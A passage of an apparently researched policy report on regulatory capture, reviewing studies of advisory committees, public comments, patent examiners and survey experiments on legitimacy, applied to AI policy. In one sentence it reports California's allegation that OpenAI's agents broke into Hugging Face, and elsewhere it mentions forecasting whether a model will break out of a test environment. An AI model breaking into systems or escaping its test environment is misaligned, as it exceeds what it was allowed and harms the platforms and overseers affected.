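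These estimates depend on the model, because no separate record shows which drugs deserved approval. The software also learned what counts as a favourable signal from the members' own explanations of their votes. Still, the results suggest that an AI council could gain more from extra time to question company engineers than from another change of members. Most of the committees behaved as if discussion could end only when everyone was ready to vote, so a lone dissenter could keep asking questions. An AI council would lose some of that benefit if its chair could cut off debate.

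Some of the committees' patient and consumer representatives, who might be expected to offset any bias towards industry, have ties to industry-funded groups. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026; Kanter is the Pham-Kanter of the earlier study) examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group had received money from the sponsor itself. The committees often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. The study did not test whether the ties affected votes, and a patient group may want a new drug approved whoever funds the group. An official who relies on opposing biases still needs to check that they are opposed, including on AI panels whose union or charity members take money from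 AI companies.

### Biased comments on dangerous chemicals

European chemical regulation offers evidence from open consultations rather than committees. Under an EU law called REACH, the European Commission can add a hazardous chemical to a list of those that companies may not use without permission, but anyone may comment first. *Environmental Regulation Informed by Biased Stakeholders* (Ambec and Coria, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, combines a mathematical model of such consultations with data on real ones.

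In one model, a regulator must authorise or ban a product and should authorise it if its benefits at least equal its harms. Firms give too little weight to the harms, and environmental groups give them too much. A firm will therefore recommend a ban only when the product is clearly bad, and an environmental group will recommend authorisation only when it is clearly good. The regulator can safely follow either of them when it argues against its usual side. When each takes its usual side, she learns only that the product is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

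For example, suppose the ratio of benefits to harms is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The firm recommends a ban only below 0.4, and the environmental group recommends authorisation only from 1.2 upwards. With only the firm's advice, the regulator would authorise everything from 0.4 up, because those products have an average ratio of 1.2, and she would be wrong 30% of the time. With advice from both, she would ban the products they disagree about, whose average ratio is 0.8, and be wrong only 10% of the time. In this example, she would do just as well with the environmental group's advice alone, because its bias is smaller. The firm's advice adds certainty about the worst products, which both want to ban.

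The bias is easy to find in practice. Ambec and Coria cite a 2017 comparison by the EU's chemicals agency of cases in which firms wanted to keep using listed chemicals. The firms estimated that the benefits were 100 times the costs, while technical experts estimated that they were 15 times the costs. The experts could also be wrong, but the gap shows how much a regulator's view might depend on who makes the estimates.

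The data cover 4,939 comments on 201 chemicals, just over half of which the Commission listed. Only 3% of comments from industry supported regulation, compared with 90% from environmental groups and 81% from national authorities, whose positions varied most from one chemical to another. For chemicals the Commission later listed, an average of 11% of industry comments supported regulation, compared with 4% for the rest. For national authorities, the averages were 90% and 78%. Support from environmental groups was almost the same for both sets of chemicals, at 94% and 92%, so it gave the Commission little help in telling chemicals apart.

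Ambec and Coria read this as evidence that regulators pay most attention to comments that tell them something new. They do not claim that the comments caused the decisions, because a very dangerous chemical both attracts more support for regulation and is more likely to be listed. The model's prediction that a single firm's support for a ban should settle the matter also failed, since 40% of listed chemicals had at least one industry comment in favour, compared with 52% of unlisted ones. Once they allow for each chemical's properties, the estimated effects of support from industry and from environmental groups are similar in size and neither is precise, so the data don't establish that industry support counts for more.

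The industry category also appears to include trade unions. Ambec and Coria's December 2024 version states that most of the category's supportive comments came from "industrial entities, such as the European Trade Union Confederation". The 2026 version drops that remark but keeps the same totals. Unions have an interest in keeping carcinogens out of their members' workplaces. If they wrote many of the supportive comments, part of what looks like surprising advice from firms is ordinary advice from workers, and the finding might be better evidence of the value of hearing from labour than of how firms behave.

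The study measures how closely comments match decisions, not whether the decisions were right. Its most useful feature for AI policy is probably its attention to advisers whose position officials cannot predict. In the model, national authorities are most helpful when firms and environmental groups disagree, because either answer from the authorities is informative. Government testing institutes could play that role in AI policy if they do not always reach the same verdict. A company's request for stricter rules is harder to use because, as Ambec and Coria acknowledge, firms sometimes support regulation to hurt their rivals.

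Researchers could measure the quality of advice on AI policy more directly if advisory bodies recorded forecasts as well as recommendations. For example, each member might give a probability that a model will break out of a test environment within a year, or that a proposed audit will cost small developers more than a stated sum. After a year or two, anyone could compare the accuracy of industry, academic and union members, and check whether mixed panels made better forecasts than panels drawn from a single group.

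## Evidence for and against capture in technology regulation

Researchers have studied American federal regulations on many subjects, as well as patents, for signs that companies have shaped the rules in their own favour. They have fewer regulations to study on AI, because most American AI policy so far consists of plans, orders and voluntary agreements.

### What a finding of capture needs

Carpenter and Moss use a stricter definition of capture, which requires a stated public interest, a shift in policy away from it and deliberate industry action that contributed to the shift. They also require that the account of the public interest be specific enough for someone to prove it wrong, and that the industry's action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

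Researchers need to take their account of the public interest from a source other than the rule they suspect of capture. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Suppose a law required an agency to approve medical AI only if the maker had shown it to be safe, and the agency approved products without that evidence. A researcher could identify the departure from the law without judging whether the law was wise. However, industry may have shaped the statute too (Stigler's truck weight limits were state laws). Congress has also passed no general law regulating AI, so researchers have no statute to compare with much of federal AI policy. European researchers are better placed because they can compare a code of practice with the AI Act.

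A match between a rule and a company's wishes does not show what caused the rule. Suppose several AI companies ask an agency to drop a plan to make them publish lists of their training data, and the agency drops it. The companies may have pressured the agency, but they may also have shown that the lists would expose personal information, or a new president may have told every agency to cut rules. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) lists several such alternatives to capture, including that the public interest and the industry's sometimes coincide. It argues that generations of researchers have found correlations between rules and industry's wishes, but that few have ruled out these alternatives.

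Carpenter and Moss use limits on cotton dust in American textile mills as one example. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes once they complied, and concluded that they valued the rule because it kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because the public likes it or because American law is hard to change. They think the old airline regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, probably comes closest to meeting their standard, but they find no firm proof that the airlines' actions caused the policy.

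Some scholars would accept weaker evidence of capture. The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016) describes a panel at which the law professor Sidney Shapiro disagreed with Carpenter. Shapiro would presume capture when an agency keeps adopting what regulated firms propose, since a cautious regulator would sometimes insist on more protection. That seems a sensible way to choose which agencies to investigate, because firms rarely write down an intention to harm the public. But it isn't enough to conclude that an agency has been captured, since firms may have learned to propose only what the agency would accept anyway.

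Participants' complaints are even weaker evidence. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, argues that groups are more likely to call a process captured when they did not get what they wanted from it.

### How comments change American rules

American rulemaking is unusually well documented because agencies publish the draft rule, the comments and the final rule. Researchers can therefore check whether the rule changed in the way each commenter asked.

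Early studies found little sign that business dominated rulemaking. Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, cites work by Marissa Golden and William West suggesting that few major changes happen at the comment stage. A 2002 study of comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission found little evidence of disproportionate business influence.

Jason and Susan Webb Yackee reached a different result in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Final rules tended to move in the direction business commenters wanted, but the researchers found no such influence for other commenters. Businesses also had more influence when they made up a larger share of commenters.

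Businesses may simply write more useful comments. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Businesses usually bear most of a rule's costs and can describe them in detail. An agency that followed its best-informed commenters could therefore produce the Yackees' result without being captured. Better information is a weaker explanation for why business influence grew with business's share of the comments, since a tenth company that repeats a point adds little information. But officials may infer from a large turnout that a rule will be costly.

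Susan Webb Yackee's later study of 36 Department of Transportation rules found that businesses took part heavily and seemed to influence some rules, but did not dominate. State and local governments also commented, and she thinks the different information they supplied may have protected the department from capture, which is roughly what the economic models of advice would predict.

Comments are only part of the lobbying. Yackee's survey of early participants suggests that private conversations with officials before a rule is drafted help put some subjects on the agenda and keep others off it. If a company persuades an agency never to propose a rule, there will be no comments to study. Lobbyists get another chance at the end, when the White House budget office reviews important rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that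 went through this review. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups had. Their later study of rules lobbied at this stage found that an average of 18% of the text changed during the review.

Governments can also skip the comment stage. *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used a "good cause" exception to rescind regulations without public comment, and how the European Commission has sped up its procedures for preparing laws. Researchers who rely on comments will therefore miss some of the decisions in which corrosive capture, the kind that weakens rules, would be most likely to appear.

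Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and finds that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments come with no change to the binding text. Tran and colleagues report that agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials acknowledge comments so that the rule will survive in court, while keeping the policy they wanted.

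Love's findings suggest that well-funded groups don't get whatever they ask for, but they are weaker evidence against capture of individual rules. About a third of the citations came with a change, and a company may gain more from one altered clause than it loses from ten rejected requests. Agencies also have most reason to answer the groups that can afford to sue them, so a long reply may reflect fear of a lawsuit as much as independence.

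Counting separate obligations instead of whole documents suggests that drafts change more than the early studies implied. Andrew Leahey, writing in Yale Journal on Regulation's *Notice & Comment*, uses this method and reports that only a third of proposed obligations survive to the final rule. That does not show who removed the rest. According to Tran and colleagues, other recent studies that use computers to read large numbers of comments find at best a weak association between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

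The research makes it likely that business comments often carry extra weight, especially when nobody opposes them. This is evidence of influence but not of capture. To show capture, the studies would have had to define the public interest and show that the rules departed from it.

### Who supplies evidence on AI

Tran and colleagues' November 2026 study applies this kind of research to AI, but it measures what commenters submit, not what agencies do with it. If companies use comments for information capture, their comments should contain more technical material than other commenters' do.

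The researchers searched the Federal Register for AI-related terms and got 208 results. They kept 40 calls for comment that were closely related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. To find the evidence in the comments left after exclusions, they first marked citations by hand in about 100 comments. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract citations from all of them, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. Compared with the hand-marked comments, the model found about 90% of the sentences with citations, and about 82% of the sentences it picked out were correct.

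They sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Simple rules classified most of them, and a second model, Claude Opus 5, looked up many of the rest. The researchers checked 623 of its confident answers and found that 620 were right. They then compared how many sources different groups cited in comments of the same length, using a statistical model that accounted for organisations that comment repeatedly and for calls that attract more citations than others.

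| Commenter | Expected citations at typical length | Ratio to business |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.67 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.15 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 2.32 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.40 |

Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation, and they mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They also point out that AI companies often call for "evidence-based policymaking" while supplying less evidence than others.

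The study makes one route to information capture look less likely, but leaves others open. Wendy Wagner worried about the total volume of material, which the study partly leaves out by comparing comments of equal length. In its model, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, so a company could close the gap with a university by writing twice as much. The study also counts trade associations separately from businesses, although they often speak for companies and cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses. Counting them as industry would make the gap smaller.

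Citation counts also poorly measure the information that gives AI companies most of their advantage. A developer can write that its own tests found no problem, while a university has to cite a published paper on how often models fail. The developer's statement adds nothing to the citation count but may matter more to an official who cannot run the tests. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that businesses may rely on their own authority. They also do not know what effect any citation had, and many of the calls have not yet led to a regulation.

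The researchers found no reliable difference between how much businesses and others cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as an earlier study had found for the food industry. Just 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, made 55% of the self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. However, unreviewed papers are common in AI and made up 42% of all the research cited.

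### What the missing short comments would change

Tran and colleagues dropped comments shorter than two pages, which made up about three-quarters of the total. This probably has little effect on the comparison between businesses and universities, because individuals wrote most of the short comments and most of the others were form letters. If some small firms also sent short comments without sources, including them would probably make business look even less well documented. The researchers also excluded attached reports, but only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, and most of those were duplicates or supporting material.

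The exclusion matters much more for who appears to be taking part. Businesses were the largest group in the final sample, with 27% of the comments. If none of the excluded comments came from businesses, then businesses wrote only about 5% of everything submitted. Most of the comments officials received came from individuals.

Short comments can also contain information without citing a source. Tran and colleagues give two examples of the near-identical letters they removed, one from an animation artist and one from the owner of a small animation company. Both objected that AI firms had trained their systems on the work of people like them without consent or payment and were now competing with them. Mass letters like these seldom change a rule, according to an earlier study that Tran and colleagues cite. But officials can learn from them who opposes a policy and why, and a study that counts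 citations will miss that.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

The strongest causal evidence from technology policy concerns patents. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether inventors may stop others from using their inventions. Many leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file applications for inventors. Until then, they rule on applications from firms that might hire them.

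Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reports the increase as 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, which implies that examiners would otherwise have granted about two-thirds of the applications.

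That pattern could be innocent. A firm might file better applications, or an examiner might pick the easy ones. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann works, points out that a firm might also hire an examiner because it had a good experience with her. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested these explanations in several ways:

- The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not choose easy ones.
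- The researchers compared the same examiner's decisions on different firms, and the same firm's results with different examiners. The effect remained, so it does not come only from generous examiners or good firms.
- Examiners were also more lenient towards firms in the same postal area as their eventual employer, with grant rates 6.2% to 11% higher. Those firms did not hire them, but might have.
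- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring heavily.
- Examiners who later left for law firms favoured firms near their old university, a good predictor of where they would end up working. Examiners who stayed at the office did not. They had all chosen a university long before they saw the applications, so a firm's gratitude cannot explain this result.

The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality, and examiners had narrowed the patents' claims less. The study therefore has something close to an independent measure of the public interest, which most research on comments lacks. However, a rarely cited patent can still protect a useful invention.

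The study does not prove that the firms intended to influence officials. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding or a social norm would leave the same pattern as an explicit agreement. Law firms may only have wanted staff who knew the office. On Carpenter and Moss's definition, the study therefore shows that the hope of a job can influence an official's decisions, but not that an industry set out to influence them. Patents that the office should have refused still harm competitors, whatever the firms intended.

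The result may not hold for every agency. Earlier studies tended not to find capture among bank examiners, and another study found that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission hired the harsher prosecutors. Future employers may want proof of skill more than favours. Tabakovic and Wollmann decline to recommend limits on where examiners may work next, because such limits might put off talented applicants and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

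Government institutes that test AI models have a similar problem, since developers would like to hire many of the people who do the testing. The patent study would be hard to repeat there because the institutes test few models and do not assign them to staff at random, so a favorable report might mean only that the model was safe.

### From company submissions to the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the US government asked for comments on a national plan for AI and received more than 10,000. The White House published America's AI Action Plan that July. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student research paper by Dinesh from Georgetown University, compares the plan with the submissions of seven large companies. The table sets this comparison beside other possible reasons for each policy.

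| What the plan proposed | What companies had asked for | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres, with exemptions from environmental review and a possible nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act | Six companies wanted faster permits. OpenAI suggested the exemptions and Meta the nationwide permit | In January 2025 Trump had ordered agencies to speed up energy projects, partly through Clean Water Act permits |
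| Less federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules | Amazon, Google and OpenAI wanted federal law to override state rules | The administration already favoured deregulation |
| Support for open models, which anyone can download | Meta made this its top priority | The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model in January |
| More federal testing of AI models | Amazon and Anthropic asked for it | A federal institute had been testing models since the Biden administration |
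| Stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips | Google, OpenAI and Meta wanted looser controls | Officials worried about China |

The permits are the best evidence of influence. Many people might want data centres built faster, but few would independently suggest a nationwide permit under one section of the Clean Water Act. Dinesh concludes that the government deliberately took parts of the plan from the companies' comments. That seems likely for the details, though the January order shows that officials were already thinking about the same law. Meta may have given them the idea of applying that law to data centres, but not the wish to weaken environmental review.

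Dinesh's broader argument is weaker. He writes that the similarities are no coincidence because agencies must consider the comments they receive, but that duty applies to binding rules, and the plan was not one. He also compares the plan only with companies' submissions. If universities, electricity suppliers and local governments asked for some of the same things, the similarities would be weaker evidence of Meta's or OpenAI's influence. On open models, for instance, he infers Meta's influence from the silence of the other large companies, but many researchers and start-ups wanted open models too.

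Dinesh treats export controls as the main case in which companies lost. But in May 2025, two months before the plan appeared, the government announced it would rescind the Biden-era chip export rule that Google and OpenAI had criticised. Anthropic had asked for tighter controls. When companies disagree, almost any policy will match what one of them wanted, so a researcher who looks only for matches will find industry influence whatever the government does.

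The companies fared worse on copyright. OpenAI and Google had asked the government to protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted work, but the plan did not mention copyright. The animators' letters objected to this kind of demand, so they may have been sent to this consultation. Officials may have listened to artists, or they may have preferred to leave the question to the courts, which were already considering it.

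The plan is therefore decent evidence that companies influenced American AI policy, but poor evidence that they captured it. Because no statute defined what the plan was supposed to achieve, a critic would have to show, for example, that faster permits do more damage to rivers and wetlands than the data centres are worth. To show who caused the policy, researchers would need the plan's early drafts and officials' correspondence to see whether a proposal appeared before or after a company suggested it.

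### When AI companies lost in 2026

Several events in 2026 went against AI companies. Capture comes in degrees, so a defeat can refute the claim that an industry controls a government without ruling out improper influence on particular rules.

The industry's clearest defeat came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the order as part of a system that works like licensing, although the administration calls its framework for early access to models voluntary. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An industry that controlled the federal government would have been very unlikely to let it take a leading company's best products off the market.

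But the models returned on 1 July, after 19 days, and rivals could keep selling theirs in the meantime, so a government that stops one company's product can help its competitors. If officials now decide case by case who may release a model, companies have a strong reason to seek their favour, and Stigler would have expected the largest to benefit. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, so outsiders can't check whether it treats companies alike. The order is good evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole controls the government, but it provides little evidence about whether the new system will be captured.

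California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made it foreseeable that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as they did in July. The suit shows that at least one government is willing to confront a leading developer, but it is weaker evidence than the export order because OpenAI has not lost anything yet and may settle on easy terms. It is also not evidence about federal agencies. The case gives some support to Dickinson's argument for relying on general law, since a state's lawyers deal with every industry and depend less on AI companies than a specialist AI regulator would.

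The midterm elections are the weakest of these cases as evidence against capture. The losses of candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs show that company money does not reliably win elections, but it could still affect rules. Legislators who feared that money may have dropped AI bills months earlier, and there is little record of bills that nobody introduced.

The industry was also divided. Anthropic had funded a group that supports regulation, so the election results were partly a defeat of some AI companies by another. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that pro-safety groups did well and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. If the new Congress writes such a law, checking whether the final text still does what its sponsors said it was for will be a better test of capture than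 the election.

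## How membership affects public trust and acceptance

Few people will ever compare a company's comments on a rule with the final text. They are much more likely to read that the government has filled its science council with technology executives, and to judge the process by that. Membership may therefore affect whether the public believes industry has captured the process, even where it has no effect on actual capture.

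Political scientists have tested this mostly through survey experiments, in which they randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a scenario and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute a large enough difference in the average answers to whatever they varied. Nearly all of these experiments concern subjects such as cars, food and pesticides, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

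### Invitations to a parliamentary hearing

In *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, Rasmussen and Reher (2022) surveyed about 9,350 people in Germany, the UK and the US. Each respondent read two short scenarios about their national parliament. In one, parliament voted on tax cuts for companies that make hybrid cars, and the main stakeholders were business and environmental groups. In the other, it voted on limits on sugar in drinks, and the main stakeholders were business and consumer groups.

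The stories varied whom parliament had invited to give evidence: equal numbers from both sides, more business groups, more cause groups, or neither side. Rasmussen and Reher also varied whether parliament adopted the policy, whether each side liked the decision, and whether most of the public did. Respondents then rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the process was fair, that it was democratic, and that policymakers had considered the views of everyone relevant. Rasmussen and Reher averaged the three answers to measure procedural legitimacy.

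Legitimacy was highest when parliament invited business groups and cause groups equally. On a five-point scale, it was 0.95 points lower when parliament invited neither, 0.49 lower when business groups dominated and 0.33 lower when cause groups did. Rasmussen and Reher divided these losses by five and reported them as almost 20, 9.8 and 6.6 percentage points. However, the top and bottom of the scale are only four points apart, so the losses are about 24%, 12% and 8% of the possible range.

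People therefore don't seem to object to interest groups as such, since they preferred a hearing dominated by business to one without either side. But the loss from business dominance was substantial, slightly larger than the difference between a decision that 70% of the public opposed and one that 70% supported (0.43 points). Respondents' own views of the policy mattered more. Those who strongly favoured the decision rated the process about 0.65 points higher than those who strongly opposed it.

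Before the experiment, Rasmussen and Reher asked the British and American respondents how much money each type of group had and how well it represented society. Respondents who saw little difference between business and cause groups hardly cared which dominated. Those who thought business groups were much richer, or much less representative, rated business dominance 0.8 to 1 point below cause-group dominance. The experiment did not include trade unions, but its results suggest that a union seat would do more for a panel's reputation where people think unions speak for most workers.

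People's reactions also depend on which groups they are active in. A later analysis of the same survey found that people active only in cause groups minded more when parliament invited fewer cause groups than when it invited fewer businesses. People active only in business groups disliked both imbalances about equally.

### Why a good outcome did not repair the loss

People still disapproved of business-dominated invitations when the neglected cause groups got the policy they wanted. Rasmussen and Reher varied the invitations and the outcome separately. When both sides liked the decision, business dominance lowered scores by 0.50 points compared with equal invitations. The drop was 0.63 points when only business liked the decision and 0.40 points when only the cause groups did. The difference between 0.50 and 0.40 was small enough to be due to chance.

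Rasmussen and Reher conclude that people value being represented in policymaking separately from the outcome. This makes sense, because a group that gets a good decision without being heard has no assurance about the next one. The survey questions may also explain part of the finding. Respondents were asked whether policymakers had considered all relevant views, and liking a decision does not change who attended the hearing. The finding shows that a good outcome doesn't make an unbalanced process look fair, but it does not show that people would reject the outcome.

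### Accepting the procedure and accepting the decision

Beyers and Arras measured both kinds of acceptance in Belgium, among 2,138 citizens and 228 leaders of companies in industries such as food processing, packaging and restaurants. Everyone read a newspaper article about an invented proposal by the European Environment Agency to require organic packaging for all food. The article said the rule would help the environment but be expensive for industry and might raise prices. Its five versions differed only in whom the agency had consulted. The table shows how much readers accepted the procedure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

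| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups only | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups only | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Anyone, through an open consultation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| A committee of business and citizen groups | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Citizens clearly preferred the mixed committee, perhaps because they could read in the article that both sides had taken part. Beyers and Arras had expected the open consultation to rank first, since it excludes nobody. Company leaders also scored the mixed committee highest, but so few of them answered that its lead over the business-only committee and the open consultation could be chance. Still, their answers give no sign that they prefer a business-only committee.

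Citizens thought a business-only Belgian committee was no better than consulting nobody, whereas Rasmussen and Reher's respondents rated a business-dominated hearing well above no hearing. The likely reason is that the hearing included some cause groups, though they were outnumbered, while the Belgian committee had none. If so, people see a difference between giving cause groups a minority of the places and giving them none. The President's science council is closer to the Belgian committee because it has no members from labour or civil society.

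Who the agency consulted made no clear difference to whether people accepted the packaging rule itself. Acceptance was about 0.71 among citizens and 0.60 among company leaders. Political views mattered more, with the most right-wing citizens scoring 0.23 lower than the most left-wing.

Beyers and Arras did find an indirect connection. Among the third of citizens with the lowest opinion of the procedure, predicted acceptance of the rule fell from 0.72 on the far left to 0.36 on the far right. Among the third with the highest opinion of it, predicted acceptance fell only from 0.91 to 0.80. A procedure that people respect might therefore help them accept a rule they dislike. But Beyers and Arras randomly assigned the consultation, not people's opinion of it. Some people may have thought well of the procedure because they liked the rule. Beyers and Arras acknowledge that this evidence does not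 prove cause and effect.

The experiment may also understate the effect on acceptance of decisions. Most Belgians already liked the rule, and people who are happy with a decision have little reason to ask who was consulted. Rasmussen and Reher cite laboratory experiments in which students were less accepting of the decision when an invented advisory body on carbon dioxide storage heard only environmental groups or only industry.

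This evidence partly supports Schmidt's theory that a well-run process earns little credit and cannot make up for a bad policy. Belgian citizens rated the procedure higher when the committee was mixed, which counts against the first claim, although their rating reached only the middle of the scale. The second claim fits the evidence better, because the higher rating did not carry over directly to the decision.

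### When the manufacturer supplies the evidence

People can care about who supplies the evidence as well as who attends. Zeitlin, van der Duin and colleagues (2023), in *Governance Reforms and Public Acceptance of Regulatory Decisions*, asked 9,022 people in six EU countries to rate procedures for approving pesticides. The procedures varied at random in features such as who decides, which studies count and what happens to food prices. Support was 15 percentage points higher when regulators considered all relevant studies than when they considered only the manufacturer's, a difference about twice as large as the drop in support when a procedure would raise food prices by 3%. The result suggests that people dislike the reliance on industry evidence that underlies information capture when someone points it out to them.

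The researchers then asked whether farmers should be allowed to use glyphosate, a widely used and controversial weedkiller. They showed each respondent one of the procedures that person had rated highest, and asked whether they would accept the opposite of their own answer if regulators had decided it that way. Some respondents had not supported any procedure, so they saw one they disliked least. The odds of a more accepting answer were about twice as high among respondents who supported the procedure they saw as among those who did not.

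This evidence that better procedures can win acceptance for unwelcome decisions is not as strong as Zeitlin and colleagues believe, because they did not assign support for the procedures at random. People who trust regulators may both rate procedures highly and accept decisions they dislike. The procedures also did not vary in which stakeholders took part. But another of their findings probably applies to AI. Opponents of glyphosate were much less willing to accept its approval than supporters were to accept a ban. People who think an AI product is dangerous may be similarly reluctant to accept its approval, however good the procedure.

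### An advisory board with an industry majority

The experiment closest to the dispute over the President's science council concerns a real board that gives scientific advice to the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 2017 the agency barred scientists who held its grants from serving on the board, so the share of academics fell and the share of industry scientists rose. In *Public perceptions of federal science advisory boards depend on their composition* (2020), Drummond, Gray and colleagues described the board to 900 American adults. They told some that 80% of its scientists came from industry and 20% from universities, others that the split was even, and the rest that 80% came from universities.

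Respondents rated the board on seven-point scales. Those with average political views rated an academic-majority board 0.83 points less likely to promote business interests than an industry-majority board. They trusted it more to be unbiased, by 0.44 points, and to use the best available science, by 0.32 points. An evenly split board also rated better than an industry-majority board on some measures, but most of these differences disappeared when the researchers did not adjust for respondents' values and backgrounds.

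The result depended on respondents' politics. Each step towards the liberal end of a seven-point political scale added about 0.22 points to the academic board's lead in ratings of how unbiased each board was, while the most conservative respondents gave similar ratings whoever sat on the board. Conservatives and liberals equally expected an industry majority to promote business interests, but conservatives did not hold this against the board. A president whose supporters are mostly conservative may therefore lose little of their trust by appointing executives, and most of the trust he does lose will be among people who voted against him.

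In two British experiments with about 5,500 people in total, respondents also placed more trust in expert panels whose members came from a wider range of places and academic disciplines. The increase in trust was again smaller among people on the right.

### Women's presence, and decisions that harm the group included

Researchers have studied the presence of women more than the presence of any occupation. *All Male Panels Erode Citizens’ Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy*, by Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, describes an experiment in which Americans read about an eight-member state legislative committee on sexual harassment. The committee was either all male or half female, and it either raised or lowered the penalties. Both men and women thought the procedure more legitimate when women were present, whatever the committee decided. The same was true when the subject was cruelty to farm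 animals, which has no special connection to women.

Women's presence made no difference to respondents' views of the decision itself when the committee raised the penalties for harassment. But when it lowered them, respondents thought better of the decision if women had taken part, and this effect was especially strong among men.

Kao, Lust and colleagues (2023), in *Female Representation and Legitimacy*, found that gender-balanced committees slightly improved public opinion in Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia, where conservative views about women are more common and the researchers had expected a backlash. They telephoned 4,754 people and played them a mock radio report about a committee on domestic violence. Having equal numbers of women and men on the committee improved opinions of the procedure by about 13% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and of the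 decision by 7%. The content of the decision mattered much more, as raising the penalties improved opinions of the decision about eight and a half times as much as gender balance did.

These studies used issues on which most people know, or think they know, what women want. In 2023 a British survey of more than 10,000 people instead used issues on which women disagree: a compulsory waiting period before an abortion, paid leave for women during their periods, and more state support for childcare. Respondents read about a parliamentary committee that was mostly male, evenly split between men and women, or mostly female, and rated the fairness of its decisions on a ten-point scale. The table gives the change in points compared with a mostly male committee.

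| Decision | Equal numbers | Mostly women |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce the abortion waiting period | +1.08 | +1.02 |
| Reject the abortion waiting period | +0.85 | +0.81 |
| Refuse menstrual leave | +1.16 | +1.25 |
| Grant menstrual leave | +0.55 | −0.41 |

A balanced committee can therefore make people somewhat more accepting of decisions that harm the group it includes. Respondents thought it fairer to refuse women leave, or to restrict abortion, when women had helped to decide. Their agreement with the refusal of leave was also 0.45 points higher when the committee was balanced, although their own opinion of the policy had not changed. Men and women reacted in much the same way.

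The Belgian company leaders are a counterexample. The packaging rule would have cost their industries money, yet they were no more willing to accept it when business groups had sat on the committee. This may be because so few of them took part in the study. Another possible explanation is that business leaders know what the rule will cost and don't need to infer it from the committee's membership. Someone with no strong view on menstrual leave, by contrast, might take women's presence on the committee as a sign that the decision is reasonable.

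This should worry nurses and teachers as much as it encourages them. Suppose a health ministry wants hospitals to replace some night staff with monitoring software. If its advisory council includes two nurses, the public may accept the council's recommendation more readily than if the members were all executives, even if the nurses argued against it and lost the vote. The experiments told respondents what the committee decided but not how the women on it voted, so respondents could easily have assumed that the women agreed. A nurse who disagreed could protect herself by insisting that the council publish her dissent.

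Any group can meet objections when it makes a decision that benefits people like its own members. The fall in the table's last row occurred when a mostly female committee gave women a benefit, and the objections came largely from people who already opposed the policy. In Rasmussen and Reher's experiment, business dominance reduced legitimacy most when only business liked the result. A council of AI executives that recommends lighter rules for AI companies is likely to meet this reaction, and so is a council of union officials that recommends more power for unions.

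### The few experiments on AI bodies

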